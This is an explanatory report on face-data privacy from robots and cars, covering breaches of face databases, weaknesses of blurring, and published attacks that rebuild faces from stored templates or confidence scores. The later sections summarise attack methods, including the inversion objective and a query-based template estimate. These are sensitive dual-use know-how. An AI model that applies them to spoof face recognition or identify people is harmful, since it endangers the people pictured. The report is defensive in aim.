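Anyone who can control a robot can often access its camera too, because an owner's app needs both. Azdoufal was trying to steer his vacuum when he accidentally discovered the exposed data. In 2024, according to The Verge, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums and used them to chase pets and shout racist slurs. Unlike the Romo and Unitree findings, those were real attacks on owners.

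A robot vacuum can do little physical damage, but a G1 weighs about 40 kilograms and could do more. Laflamme warns that an attacker with full control could spy through its camera and microphone, alter its perception software and turn off collision detection. But access to a machine's recordings does not always bring control of it. Nothing in the Reuters investigation suggests that the Tesla workers could steer a customer's car.

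A company can reduce the danger by setting separate permissions for reading data and sending commands. A repair technician might need access to a robot's battery readings but not to its live video or steering.

### How footage of bystanders becomes face data

A video of a street becomes face data once somebody runs face recognition on it, possibly years after the recording. The time and place of the recording then show where each recognised person was and when.

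Distance limits how many people the software can recognise. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and takes images 1,920 pixels wide, a person's eyes are about 35 pixels apart at 3 metres but only about 10 pixels apart at 10 metres. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026) treats face images with fewer than 30 pixels between the eyes as severely degraded. By that standard, a household robot will often record usable faces, while a car will mainly get them from people close by.

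Software can also try to restore a poor image before searching for a match. The same paper describes a system that removes noise and blur, then generates missing facial detail. Restoration may make more bystanders recognisable, but because the generated detail is partly a guess, it could make an innocent person resemble somebody else.

A Tesla owner can turn off data collection on the touchscreen, but a pedestrian may not know that the car is recording. The Dutch regulator concluded that owners, not Tesla, were legally responsible for Sentry Mode recordings. After the regulator's inquiry, Tesla made the headlights pulse to warn people nearby when the car is recording.

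### How well blurring hides a face

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it. This can look effective while preserving nearly all the information. Take a row of four pixels with values 10, 30, 20 and 60, next to a black border with value 0. If the blur averages each pixel with the one to its left, the result is 5, 20, 25 and 40. Anyone who knows the method can recover the original from left to right:

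- 2 × 5 − 0 = 10
- 2 × 20 − 10 = 30
- 2 × 25 − 30 = 20
- 2 × 40 − 20 = 60

Pixelation instead gives every pixel in a block the same value. With blocks of two pixels, the row becomes 20, 20, 40, 40. The first block could have been 10 and 30, or 15 and 25, so nobody can calculate the original from the result alone.

*Privacy Blur* (2025) concludes that blurring offers no privacy guarantee. Real blurring software often rounds its results, which makes the exact original harder to recover, but an attacker may not need it. They can blur labelled examples in the same way and train a model to recognise them. In the paper's experiments, such attacks succeeded on blurred digits and licence plates. With suitable settings, pixelation was more resistant, as was blurring combined with random noise. The experiments did not use faces, so they give no recognition rate for pedestrians, but they show that a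 model may still recognise what is in an image that a person cannot read.

Covering the face with a solid mask is safer. *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026) removes all the facial pixels before uploading an image, and describes the result as containing no information about the person's facial identity. That is true of the deleted pixels, but the person's hair, clothes and location may still reveal who they are. Masking also removes details that engineers may want, such as where a pedestrian is looking.

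Some newer methods try to keep those details by replacing each face with an artificial one. *HYDRO* (2026) warns that the replacement can retain traces that let someone reconstruct the original face. Its method pushes the new face away from the original identity and adds noise to hide the traces. The paper reports that this was the only method of its type to withstand reconstruction, though future attacks may be stronger.

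All of these methods first have to find the face. Suppose a pedestrian appears in 40 images and a detector has a 99 per cent chance of finding the face in each. If the errors are independent, the chance of leaving the face uncovered at least once is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. One clear image may be enough to identify the person. Laboratory comparisons can miss this problem. *How Private is Private?* (2026), for example, discards images in which its software finds no face or more than one, and such images are common on a street.

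### Limiting access and storage

Per-device permissions would have prevented the Romo exposure. A developer can test them by logging in as one owner and requesting another owner's data. The developer should repeat the test on every server, since DJI's first fix missed some. The server should refuse every request unless a rule explicitly allows it.

End-to-end encryption adds protection if a permission check fails. Strictly defined, it means that only the robot and its owner's phone hold the keys. If the server sent Ben's video to Ana by mistake, she could not watch it, and neither could the company's staff. DJI now advertises end-to-end encryption for the Romo. Tesla could not use it for recordings that its workers had to label.

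Processing data on the device keeps most recordings off the company's servers. Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* reports that the Romo 2 will get a Local Data Mode from the last quarter of 2026. This mode cuts the app's internet connection, so photos and videos do not reach outside servers, but owners presumably cannot check on their home from elsewhere. Local processing also does not protect against someone who takes over the robot itself, as researchers did with Unitree robots over Bluetooth.

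Keeping footage for less time limits how much an intruder can find. Sentry Mode now keeps at most ten minutes of footage instead of an hour. DJI lets Romo owners delete recordings automatically every 14 days, but they have to turn this on. Deleting old footage does not stop an intruder from watching live video or saving a copy.

Access logs record who opened which data. Azdoufal's laptop reached about 12 new devices per second during the demonstration, while most customers own one or two, so a simple limit per account could have stopped it early. Logs are less useful against employees whose job involves opening thousands of recordings. At Tesla, a log might have shown that a worker viewed a clip, but not that the worker took a screenshot and shared it. Tesla could have reduced the harm by removing the location and covering faces before labellers saw the images.

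Disclosure programmes give outsiders a way to report flaws, often for payment. DJI says more than 300 researchers have submitted findings over nearly a decade. These programmes work only if the company responds. In 2025, Makris and Finisterre published their findings before a fix was available because Unitree had not responded to them. In 2026, Unitree fixed the cloud flaw before Laflamme published his.

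The US government has instead restricted robots by where they are made. According to the law firm Steptoe, the communications regulator, the FCC, barred new foreign-made models of advanced robots on 28 July 2026 from getting the approval they need to be sold, citing risks that included hacking. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reports that the rule also covers many robot vacuums. The rule may keep some insecure products off the market, but it does not require American manufacturers to check who owns a robot or to limit what their staff can watch.

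## Breaches of face databases

Robots and cars mostly collect faces as a by-product, but other organisations collect them to open doors, check travellers or confirm a customer's age, and often store a name with each face. Anyone who obtains such a database can use it to identify by name people in a car's or robot's recordings.

News reports use "breach" to mean exposure, theft or misuse. Data is exposed when people without permission can reach it, stolen when somebody takes a copy, and misused when somebody uses that copy, for instance to open a bank account in another person's name. An outsider can prove exposure by opening the files. Proving theft requires server logs or finding the data somewhere else. Misuse is even harder to trace because a fraudster may have got the same details from another leak.

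### BioStar 2

BioStar 2, made by the South Korean company Suprema, is a web-based system that opens doors by recognising faces and fingerprints. On 5 August 2019, a team led by researchers Noam Rotem and Ran Locar found that they could read much of its database in a browser by changing the search terms in a web address. vpnMentor's *Data Breach in Biometric Security Platform Affecting Millions of Users* (2019) reports a total of more than 27.8 million records, or 23 gigabytes.

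The 27.8 million records included logs of staff entering and leaving secure areas, so one employee could account for hundreds of them. The team reported over 1 million fingerprint records and also found face recognition data and photographs, but did not say how many. The disclosure mentions that London's Metropolitan Police used AEOS, another company's access system that had recently added BioStar 2, but it doesn't report finding any police data.

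BioStar 2 stored passwords as plain text, and some were as weak as "abcd1234". An intruder could have logged in as an administrator, enrolled their own face and walked into the building. The team described this attack but did not report trying it. It would target enrolment, like the attacks in the section on training data.

Suprema closed the database on 13 August, six days after the team first contacted the company. Identity Week's *Firm claims data breach in biometric security platform* reports that Suprema promised to make announcements if it found a definite threat. The disclosure contains no evidence that criminals had found the database first.

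### The US border trial

In 2018, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began photographing people in moving cars at the Anzalduas crossing in Texas to test whether software could match them with photographs the government already held. Perceptics, a subcontractor of Unisys, supplied the cameras. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security later investigated how photographs from the test leaked.

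According to DHS OIG's *Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020), Perceptics staff copied photographs to an unencrypted USB drive during three visits to the site to maintain equipment. Unisys found that the staff wanted the photographs to improve performance. They put the photographs on a company server in Tennessee without CBP's knowledge. By 13 May 2019, an attacker had broken into the company's network and demanded 20 bitcoin. Perceptics did not pay, and the attacker published more than 9,000 files.

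The network held about 184,000 image files of travellers' faces, or 100,000 after CBP removed duplicates. CBP found 19 of them on the dark web, the only ones known to have been published. The inspector general counts all 184,000 as compromised, which is reasonable because the attacker had access to the network. The network also held 105,000 licence plate images from earlier projects, which Perceptics had kept beyond the permitted year.

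Unisys's contract required it to report an incident within an hour, but CBP learned of the theft from a news article about a week after Perceptics had told Unisys. CBP then disabled the USB ports and had Unisys end the subcontract. It also suspended Perceptics from new government contracts but lifted the suspension after about three months. CBP's privacy staff rated the risk to travellers as low, and the stolen pictures were not linked to names or other personal details.

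CBP rejected the finding that it had not adequately protected the data. Nextgov's *DHS watchdog weighs in on 2019 biometrics leak* (2020) quotes CBP's chief accountability officer blaming "a subcontractor who disregarded the terms of their contract". But Perceptics staff copied the data even though they had completed their privacy training and signed the rules. Blocking USB ports or encrypting the files would have made the copying much harder.

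### Outabox

Outabox supplied Australian clubs with sign-in kiosks that could scan visitors' faces, partly to recognise problem gamblers who had asked to be kept out. In 2024, an anonymous website claimed to hold more than a million records from Outabox's systems and let people search for their names. It said the records included face recognition data, driving licence scans and signatures, and alleged that Outabox had given the data to overseas developers and then failed to pay them. Police in New South Wales arrested a man and charged him with blackmail.

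The search function showed that someone outside Outabox had at least some of the data. The total and the story about the developers came from the website's operator, who had an interest in embarrassing the company.

### ClarityCheck

ClarityCheck is a US-registered service that lets customers upload a photograph to find out who is in it. In August 2026, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported that ClarityCheck's image store had no password. According to Information Security Buzz, he counted 9,042,977 files (450.2 gigabytes), most of them in folders named "faces" and "profiles". The files included pictures of children. Many of the people pictured may never have used the service, since customers upload photographs of others.

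According to The Next Web's *A "private and secure" face-search tool left 9 million photos exposed*, ClarityCheck disputed the phrase "publicly exposed" because a visitor needed a specific web address that search engines did not list. This defence is weak because Fowler found the address in the code of the company's website, where anyone could have read it.

The number of people shown in the 9.04 million exposed files is unknown. Adlam's *ClarityCheck Left 9 Million Face-Image Files Exposed* reports the company's explanation that the files included duplicates and cropped or resized copies. The average file is only about 50 kilobytes (450.2 GB / 9.04 million), much smaller than a typical phone photograph, which fits that explanation.

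Accounts of ClarityCheck's response differ. TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* describes it as quick, while Malwarebytes' *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (2026) reports that the company ignored earlier alerts and closed the store only after WIRED contacted it in July. Fowler found no evidence of theft or misuse, but he had no access logs to examine.

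A separate flaw made ClarityCheck's lookup service return possible phone numbers and addresses for any name typed into a URL. Nobody has shown that these details were connected to the exposed photographs, but someone who identified a face by other means could have used the flaw to find where that person might live.

### IDScan.net

On 31 August 2026, a source told the security journalist Krebs (2026) about Nexus, a dark-web service selling scans of identity documents. The seller claimed to have more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada, and more than 13 million identity cards and travel documents. A blank search on the site returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each, or about 172 million documents. That count came from the seller's own site, so it could include duplicates or padding.

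Krebs traced the scans by asking friends and relatives for permission to look them up. He found nine of them, and the time stamps matched dates when they had travelled. He and his mother were scanned seconds apart on a day in June 2025 when they had both handed their licences to a Hertz clerk. Another man's scan matched a trip to Las Vegas, where a cannabis dispensary had scanned his licence. Both businesses appeared among the customers of IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks identity documents, and the infrared and ultraviolet images matched how its scanners work.

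IDScan confirmed a break-in on 4 September. Its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) states that an intruder had access to part of its cloud storage from 4 April to 2 September. The Record's *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* notes that the first version of the notice instructed search engines not to list the page.

The number of people affected is still disputed. *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the company's filing lists 13 million, and *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports at least 13 to 15 million licences. Repeat customers are unlikely to explain the gap between 13 million people and 153 million scans, because each person would have been scanned about 12 times. The seller may have exaggerated, or the company may not have finished counting, because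 its investigation was still under way.

IDScan.net's notice lists names, dates of birth and document numbers but not photographs, although a licence scan normally shows the holder's face. The company also says in the notice that it knows of no misuse. Selling the scans is misuse by the definition above, so the claim is true only in the narrower sense that nobody has publicly traced a fraud to the scans. Nexus went offline soon after Krebs published his article, but the seller and any buyers may still have copies.

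### What the evidence establishes

The table compares the five cases. Its last column gives the most serious stage for which there is good evidence.

| Case | Face data | Reported size | How it got out | Who revealed it | Stage established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioStar 2 | Photographs and face recognition data | 27.8 million records of all kinds | Database open to the internet | Researchers | Exposure |
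| US border trial | Photographs without names | 184,000 files, 100,000 without duplicates | Subcontractor's copy, then a hacker | A news article | Theft, with 19 faces published |
| Outabox | Face data and licence scans, according to the website | Over 1 million records claimed | Unclear | An anonymous website | Theft, with a blackmail charge |
| ClarityCheck | Photographs | 9.04 million files | Storage without a password | A researcher | Exposure |
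| IDScan.net | Licence scans with names | 13 million people, or 153 million licences according to the seller | Intruder in cloud storage | A journalist | Theft and sale |

The breach sizes cannot be ranked because they are counts of different things. In at least four cases, the organisation responsible for the data learned of the problem from an outsider. Its statement that it knows of no misuse is weak evidence, because if it failed to notice an intruder, it could easily miss what the intruder did.

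Claims of stolen face data can also go further than the evidence. In June 2026, the criminal group ShinyHunters published 45 gigabytes of data from Madison Square Garden, a New York arena that uses face recognition. The Next Web's *ShinyHunters published 45GB of Madison Square Garden data* describes surveillance records from up to 26 million visitors, while Biometric Update's *New York Knicks owner sued following biometric data breach* says the group claimed 26 million visits, which could be far fewer people. Have I Been Pwned's *Madison Square Garden Sports Data Breach*, an entry in a public catalogue of leaks, lists names, contact details and customer service records but no face data. The catalogue may have left out face data, but a leak of face templates remains unconfirmed.

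### Photographs and templates

A thief can enrol a stolen photograph in any face recognition system, because each system computes its own template from the picture. A stolen template, by contrast, works mainly with the model that produced it.

In the first section's example, a network turned an enrolled photograph into the template (2, 1, 2) and a new picture of the same person into (2, 2, 1). The two templates scored 0.89 against each other. Suppose a second network does the same but then moves the last number to the front and reverses its sign. For the same two pictures, it produces (−2, 2, 1) and (−1, 2, 2), which also score (2 + 4 + 2) / 9, or 0.89. But if a thief submits the first network's template (2, 1, 2) to the second system, it scores (−4 + 2 + 2) / 9, or zero, against that system's enrolled template (−2, 2, 1).

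This protection disappears if two companies use the same model, which is likely when they buy from the same supplier. A thief may also be able to rebuild a face from a template, as the next section explains.

Fowler and vpnMentor both warn that people cannot change their faces the way they change a password. The warning applies only partly to templates, because some schemes let a service scramble each template with a secret rule. After a leak, the service can change the rule and issue new templates that the stolen ones no longer match. It cannot do this for leaked photographs, which still show the person's face.

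The comparison with passwords is also misleading, because a password has to be secret, while a face is visible in public. A well-designed system checks that a live person is in front of the camera, so a photograph alone should not open an account. The lasting harm from a leaked photograph is that strangers can identify the person in it. The photograph needs no name attached because, as Fowler points out, the face itself can be used to search. Even a gym's member photographs are therefore sensitive. Fowler's *Nearly 500k UK Health Club Chain Members' Images Exposed* (2024) reported 474,000 images from a British chain in a database without a password. Face-matching software can identify people even after they change their names, and the security researcher Larry Baldwin told Krebs that the Nexus scans endangered people fleeing domestic violence and witnesses living under new identities.

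### European and Illinois law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow identification, for example by computing a face template. Otherwise it is ordinary personal data, which organisations must still protect and may not keep longer than necessary.

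Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, requires a company to get written consent before it scans the geometry of a face. The company must publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. BIPA excludes photographs from its definition of biometric identifiers, but courts have applied it to face scans made from photographs.

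Both laws therefore apply their strictest rules to templates, even though a photograph is more useful to a thief. A company that stores licence scans without running face recognition on them may not have to follow those rules.

In 2024, the Dutch privacy regulator fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million under the GDPR. Clearview had collected more than 30 billion photographs from the internet and computed face templates from them without asking the people pictured. It replied that it had no business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. It later advertised a database of more than 50 billion images.

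In the best-known case under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over its software for suggesting names in photographs. A judge approved the settlement in February 2021, and that November the company announced that it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the settlement was probably one cause among several. Facebook kept the photographs, so it or anyone who copied them could compute new templates.

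These cases suggest that penalties can reduce the number of stored templates when a company has assets within a court's reach and can operate without face recognition. There is much less evidence that penalties have reduced the number of stored photographs and identity documents. In December 2026, Krebs described a study of more than two dozen suppliers of ID-checking kiosks (*Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*). Many of the suppliers published nothing about how long they keep images, and suppliers often left that decision to their customers.

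Laws that require companies to notify victims are not enough. *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026), from the Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC), reports that US breaches were on course for a record year, and the centre's president said state notification laws "simply do not work". However, the number of breaches doesn't measure how much data companies hold, and few companies publish how many faces they store.

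### Collecting less and deleting sooner

To confirm that a customer is old enough, a cannabis dispensary can check the licence, record "over 21" and store neither the picture nor the number. Schneier (2026) observed in *One Million Passports Leaked Online* that a low-value system had put a high-value document at risk when almost a million passports leaked from dispensaries' identity checks. A car rental company has more reason to keep a licence number, in case of an accident or a fine, but it doesn't need six images of the card for that.

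Deleting records after a fixed period limits how old the stolen ones can be. Krebs's licence scan dated from June 2025, and IDScan.net says the break-in began in April 2026. If that date is right, the scan was still in storage at least nine months after he rented the car.

A short retention period works much better if the company also detects intruders quickly. IDScan.net advertises more than 21 million checks a month, or about 700,000 a day. Suppose a company stores that many scans, and an intruder copies everything there on arrival and every new scan afterwards:

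scans stolen = 700,000 × (days of retention + days the intruder stays)

| Retention period | Intruder stays 1 day | Intruder stays 150 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 256 million | 360 million |
| 30 days | 22 million | 126 million |
| 1 day | 1.4 million | 106 million |

Keeping scans for a day instead of a year reduces the loss by more than 99 per cent if an intruder has access for one day, but by only about 70 per cent if the intruder has access for 150 days, roughly as long as in the IDScan.net case. Not storing the scans at all would prevent the loss in both cases, unless the intruder could intercept them as they arrived.

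A written retention limit does not ensure that data is deleted. ClarityCheck promised to delete uploads after 14 days, but Fowler found older time stamps in its store. Its policy now sets a seven-day limit, which will help only if the software enforces it. Deletion also misses copies the owner doesn't know about, such as the one on the Perceptics server. Caesars Entertainment, a former customer of IDScan.net, told Krebs that it had never authorised the company to keep data from its accounts. A customer in that position needs proof of deletion as well as a contract.

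### Separate storage, separate keys and local matching

An organisation can store faces under random numbers and keep the list that links numbers to names in another system, with different passwords and administrators. A thief who breaks into only one system can't use it to match the faces to names. The border photographs had no names attached, which made them less dangerous than the licence scans. This protection weakens as face search improves, because a thief can search public photographs for the same faces.

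How well encryption protects face data depends on where the keys are kept. An encrypted USB drive would have protected the border photographs if someone had lost it on the way to Tennessee, but not after Perceptics staff had decrypted them onto their server. A cloud server that decrypts files for anyone with a valid login gives little protection against an intruder with a stolen login. An ID-checking company could instead encrypt each customer's scans with a key that only that customer holds. An intruder in the company's cloud would get unreadable files and would have to attack the customers one by one. Destroying a key would also make every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including forgotten backups.

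In *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*, McConvey (2026) expected the IDScan.net breach to renew debate about encrypted vaults and about replacing raw images with tokens (reference codes that are useless outside the system). vpnMentor had recommended that Suprema store hashes of fingerprints instead of the fingerprints themselves. An ordinary hash would not work, because two readings of the same finger never match exactly, and neither do two photographs of the same face.

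Matching faces on the user's own device avoids the need for a central database. A phone can keep the template in a protected chip, compare it with a new camera image and send only a signed confirmation to a door lock or website. To steal many people's templates, a thief would have to break into each phone separately. A car that adjusts its seat for each driver, or a household robot that tells its owners from visitors, could store its few templates the same way and erase them before it is sold.

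This works for one-to-one checks if the person has a suitable device. A club looking for excluded gamblers has to compare each visitor with a whole list, so it needs a database, though it could limit the list to people who asked to be on it. It would still have to scan every visitor's face, but it could delete each scan as soon as it found no match.

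## Rebuilding a face from a stored template

The databases in the previous section mostly held photographs. Many organisations store only face templates, which are lists of numbers, and Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, give users' privacy as the reason. A template can be useful to an attacker without the photograph, although organisations that do this assume otherwise. Nobody can recover the exact photograph from a template, because a typical one has 512 numbers, while a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. But any picture whose template is close enough to the stolen one will pass as that person.

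### How template inversion works

Template inversion uses a generator, a neural network that turns a template into a picture of a face. Let F be the face recognition network and G the generator. The attacker prepares G in three steps:

1. Collect public photographs of faces, with or without names.
2. Submit each photograph I to F and record its template, F(I).
3. Train G to make pictures from those templates that produce nearly the same templates again.

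The third step minimises a distance between two templates:

minimise over G the average of ‖F(I) − F(G(F(I)))‖²

The attacker then gives G the stolen template. If all templates have length 1, the squared distance between two of them equals 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so reducing the distance raises the score that the recognition system checks. In the first section's example, two pictures of the same person scored 0.89, a squared distance of 0.22, and the stranger scored 0.44, a squared distance of 1.11.

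A white-box attacker can compute how each change to G affects this distance, but a black-box attacker can't. For the black-box case, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023) measure the distance with another recognition network that the attacker controls, in *Face Reconstruction from Facial Templates by Learning Latent Space*. Their generator uses StyleGAN3, an existing network that generates realistic faces from an internal code, so they only have to train a small network that converts templates into these codes.

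Their training also compares the pixels of the original and rebuilt pictures, but this matters much less than template distance. In a white-box test on the recognition model ArcFace, the system accepted 0.07 per cent of faces from a generator trained on pixels alone, 80.7 per cent from one trained on template distance alone and 86.8 per cent from one trained on both.

### Acceptance by the same system and by others

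In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested template inversion with only black-box access to FaceNet, then one of the most accurate recognition models. They used photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, and set the threshold so that the system wrongly accepted 0.1 per cent of strangers. The system accepted 95.2 per cent of the rebuilt faces when it compared them with the photographs used to make the stolen templates. When it compared them with other photographs of the same people, it accepted at most 58.1 per cent, compared with 97.3 per cent of genuine photographs.

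These early pictures were small and often blurred. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, at the Swiss research institute Idiap, produced sharper ones with StyleGAN3. In *Template Inversion Attack against Face Recognition Systems using 3D Face Reconstruction* (2023), they rebuilt the head in three dimensions and turned it to find the pose that matched best. This raised ArcFace's acceptance rate from 47.6 to 64.8 per cent on one set of phone photographs.

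The next attack from Idiap needed far less computing. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2024) builds on Arc2Face, a generator that other researchers had trained on 42 million pictures. Arc2Face accepts templates from only one recognition model, so the team trained a linear map to translate other models' templates into that format. Training the map on 600 photographs took 0.38 seconds on one graphics card, and ArcFace accepted 90.8 per cent of the rebuilt faces. With 10,000 photographs, training took six seconds and acceptance rose to 95.7 per cent.

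The table compares the three black-box attacks on LFW at thresholds that let in 0.1 per cent of strangers. In the last column, the attacker uses the rebuilt face to enter a system with a different recognition model.

| Study | Source of the templates | Accepted by the same system | Accepted by other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | FaceNet | 95.2% | Not tested |
| Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel | ArcFace | 77.2% | 28–48% |
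| Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues | ArcFace | 95.7% | 53–92% |

Some of the lower rates reflect strict or inaccurate target systems rather than poor reconstructions. In the 2024 study, one model, RepVGG, accepted 67.1 per cent of faces rebuilt from its own templates but only 58.1 per cent of new photographs of the real people. A rebuilt face can be accepted more often because the attacker builds it to match the stored template, while a new photograph differs in light and pose.

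The figures in the last column may be higher than real attacks would achieve. The researchers built both systems from the same dataset, so both may have held the same photograph of each person. Someone who enrols with a bank and an employer will usually give each a different photograph.

Some recognition systems disguise the picture before processing it, to protect privacy. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, attacked four of these with a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise step by step. Four other recognition models accepted the rebuilt faces at average rates between 67.6 and 84.4 per cent, compared with 77.2 and 83.7 per cent for two ordinary systems. Disguising the picture gave little protection because the template still identified the person. Han and colleagues used thresholds that let in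 1 per cent of strangers, ten times as many as in the table, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the table's.

Another diffusion attack, *DiffMI* (2025), doesn't train a separate generator for each recognition model. The paper reports success rates 15.5 per cent higher than earlier attacks on standard systems and 9.8 per cent higher on privacy-preserving ones.

### Templates from an unknown model

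All these attackers knew which model had produced the stolen template and could query it. A thief who finds a file of templates may not know which model produced them. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt eyes, noses and mouths in more detail, and other systems accepted its faces more often. But when Shen and colleagues tested CLIP-FTI, it succeeded on 99.2 per cent of templates from ArcFace, the model it was trained for, and only 0.07 per cent of templates from another model, ElasticFace. A random face would succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time at the same threshold.

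Shen and colleagues tried to remove this limit. They sorted recognition models into five groups according to how their templates are distributed, trained a small network for one model in each group, and combined the five networks. On LFW, the systems accepted 88 to 99 per cent of faces rebuilt from the templates of the five models used in training. For six models not used in training, the rate was 25 to 37 per cent when the rebuilt face was compared with the original photograph and 15 to 17 per cent when it was compared with another picture of the person.

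The results for unfamiliar models are surprising because the numbers in a template usually mean different things in two separately trained networks, as the reshuffled template in the previous section illustrated. Each of the five small networks, used alone, did little better than chance on the unfamiliar models, so nearly all the gain came from combining them and training them further together. Other groups need to reproduce these results before anyone can assume the method works on templates from any source.

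### Rebuilding a template from match scores

An attacker may be able to reconstruct a face without stealing its template. Some commercial services compare an uploaded picture with an enrolled face and return a confidence score. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) used 100 of these scores to estimate the enrolled template, then reconstructed a face from the estimate.

Suppose the attacker submits faces whose templates x₁, x₂, … have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If the scores s₁, s₂, … are cosine similarities, the attacker can estimate the enrolled template y as

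ŷ = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + …

If templates had only three numbers, the queries could be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). An enrolled template of (0.67, 0.33, 0.67) would then produce scores of 0.67, 0.33 and 0.67, which are the template's own numbers. A hundred queries can't fully determine 512 numbers, so Kim and colleagues chose faces that cover the directions in which people's templates differ most. They also didn't know the service's internal templates, so they calculated with their own recognition model. This works because good models tend to rate the same faces as similar.

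Amazon recommends a confidence threshold of at least 99 when police use its Rekognition service. At that threshold, Rekognition accepted 92.8 per cent of the rebuilt LFW faces. When Kim and colleagues repeated an earlier 100-query attack, it succeeded 0.33 per cent of the time. They also attacked three open models at thresholds that should admit one stranger in a million, and succeeded 33 to 89 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold is therefore a weak defence against this attack.

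Hiding the score would stop outsiders, but not an employee who can read the service's internal replies. Kim and colleagues also attacked models whose training arranges templates differently. One training method cut the success rate to 41.3 per cent and another to 0.13 per cent. In both tests the attacker kept the same model for the calculations, so an attacker who trained a new one to imitate the target might do better.

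### Why the rebuilt face may look like someone else

The faces that fooled Rekognition looked unlike the people they impersonated, yet some scored higher than a second genuine photograph of the same person. One reason is that many different pictures can pass the threshold. Mai and colleagues' system accepted any similarity above 0.51, so the two templates could point up to 59 degrees apart. The attacker's training also rewards a high score rather than a recognisable likeness.

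Templates also omit much of what people notice. When Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel mapped which parts of their rebuilt faces affected the match, the area around the eyes usually mattered most, while hair, skin texture and overall face shape often mattered little. The Arc2Face attack sometimes got a person's age or ethnicity wrong. The StyleGAN3 attack failed more often for elderly and dark-skinned people, which the researchers attribute to biases in the training data.

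A poor likeness can still identify someone, because a thief can use software to search for photographs that match it. Mai and colleagues searched a gallery of 994 photographs using faces rebuilt from templates of other pictures of the same people. The right person came first in 92.8 per cent of searches. A commercial face search engine holds billions of pictures, so more strangers would match by chance.

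### Training faces, membership and linked records

Template inversion starts with one person's stored template, whereas model inversion tries to recover the face of someone in the training data from the model itself. (*DiffMI* uses "model inversion" for an attack that starts from a template.) In 2015, Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart attacked models trained to identify 40 people. Given a name, they adjusted an image until the model identified it as that person with high confidence, and the result was often recognisable.

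This method is of little use against most current face recognition systems, because developers usually discard the list of training identities and keep only the part of the network that computes templates. That leaves the attacker with no named person to target. A household robot whose model labels each family member directly would be more exposed.

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular photograph or person was in the training data. The attacker looks for signs that the model handles a picture unusually well, such as very high confidence. This works best on a model that has memorised a small dataset, and is generally weak against models trained on millions of faces, where any one picture has little influence. A correct guess can still be harmful if, for example, the training data consisted of police photographs.

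Linking templates across databases is the strongest of these attacks. If two organisations use the same model, a thief can compare their templates directly, with about the same accuracy as the recognition system. If the models differ, the linear map in the Arc2Face attack suggests that a thief who can query both could translate one set into the other. The main limit is the number of comparisons, since each one can produce a false match. Linking two databases of 10,000 people each takes 100 million comparisons, which would produce about 100,000 false matches at a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, but only 100 at a rate of one in a million.

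### In front of the camera or behind it

In a presentation attack, an attacker shows the camera a rebuilt or leaked face on a print, screen or mask. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's output with a prepared picture or video. Software can animate a single photograph so that the face blinks and turns, which makes a leaked picture useful even against a check that requires movement.

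Most acceptance rates in this section come from pictures that researchers fed directly to the recognition software. Printing and filming a picture would degrade it. Kim and colleagues did not test this, but Idiap's *GaFaR* page includes pictures captured during presentation attacks with rebuilt faces. For a phone or web check, injection can be easier than presentation because the attacker controls the device. To inject video into someone else's car or robot, the attacker would first have to take over its software or reach its wiring.

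Rebuilt faces can also help two people share one identity document. In *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion*, Colbois, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) averaged two people's templates and inverted the result to produce a face image. A passport with such an image could match either person.

Liveness detection tries to tell a live person from a print, screen or mask. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 measures it with two error rates:

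- **Missed attacks:** the share of presentation attacks that the detector classifies as genuine, reported separately for each type of attack.
- **False alarms:** the share of genuine people whom it classifies as attackers.

An average over all attacks would hide a serious weakness. A detector that catches every print but misses half of all masks has an average error of only 5 per cent if nine-tenths of the test attacks are prints. When NIST tested 82 software detectors in 2023, some caught two or three types of attack, but none caught every type. No single current error rate therefore describes the technology, and a vendor's figure is hard to interpret without a list of the attacks tested.

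The number of attempts matters too. A detector that stops all 150 attempts with one kind of mask could still have a long-run miss rate of about 2 per cent, since a detector with that rate has roughly a 5 per cent chance of stopping all 150 (0.98¹⁵⁰).

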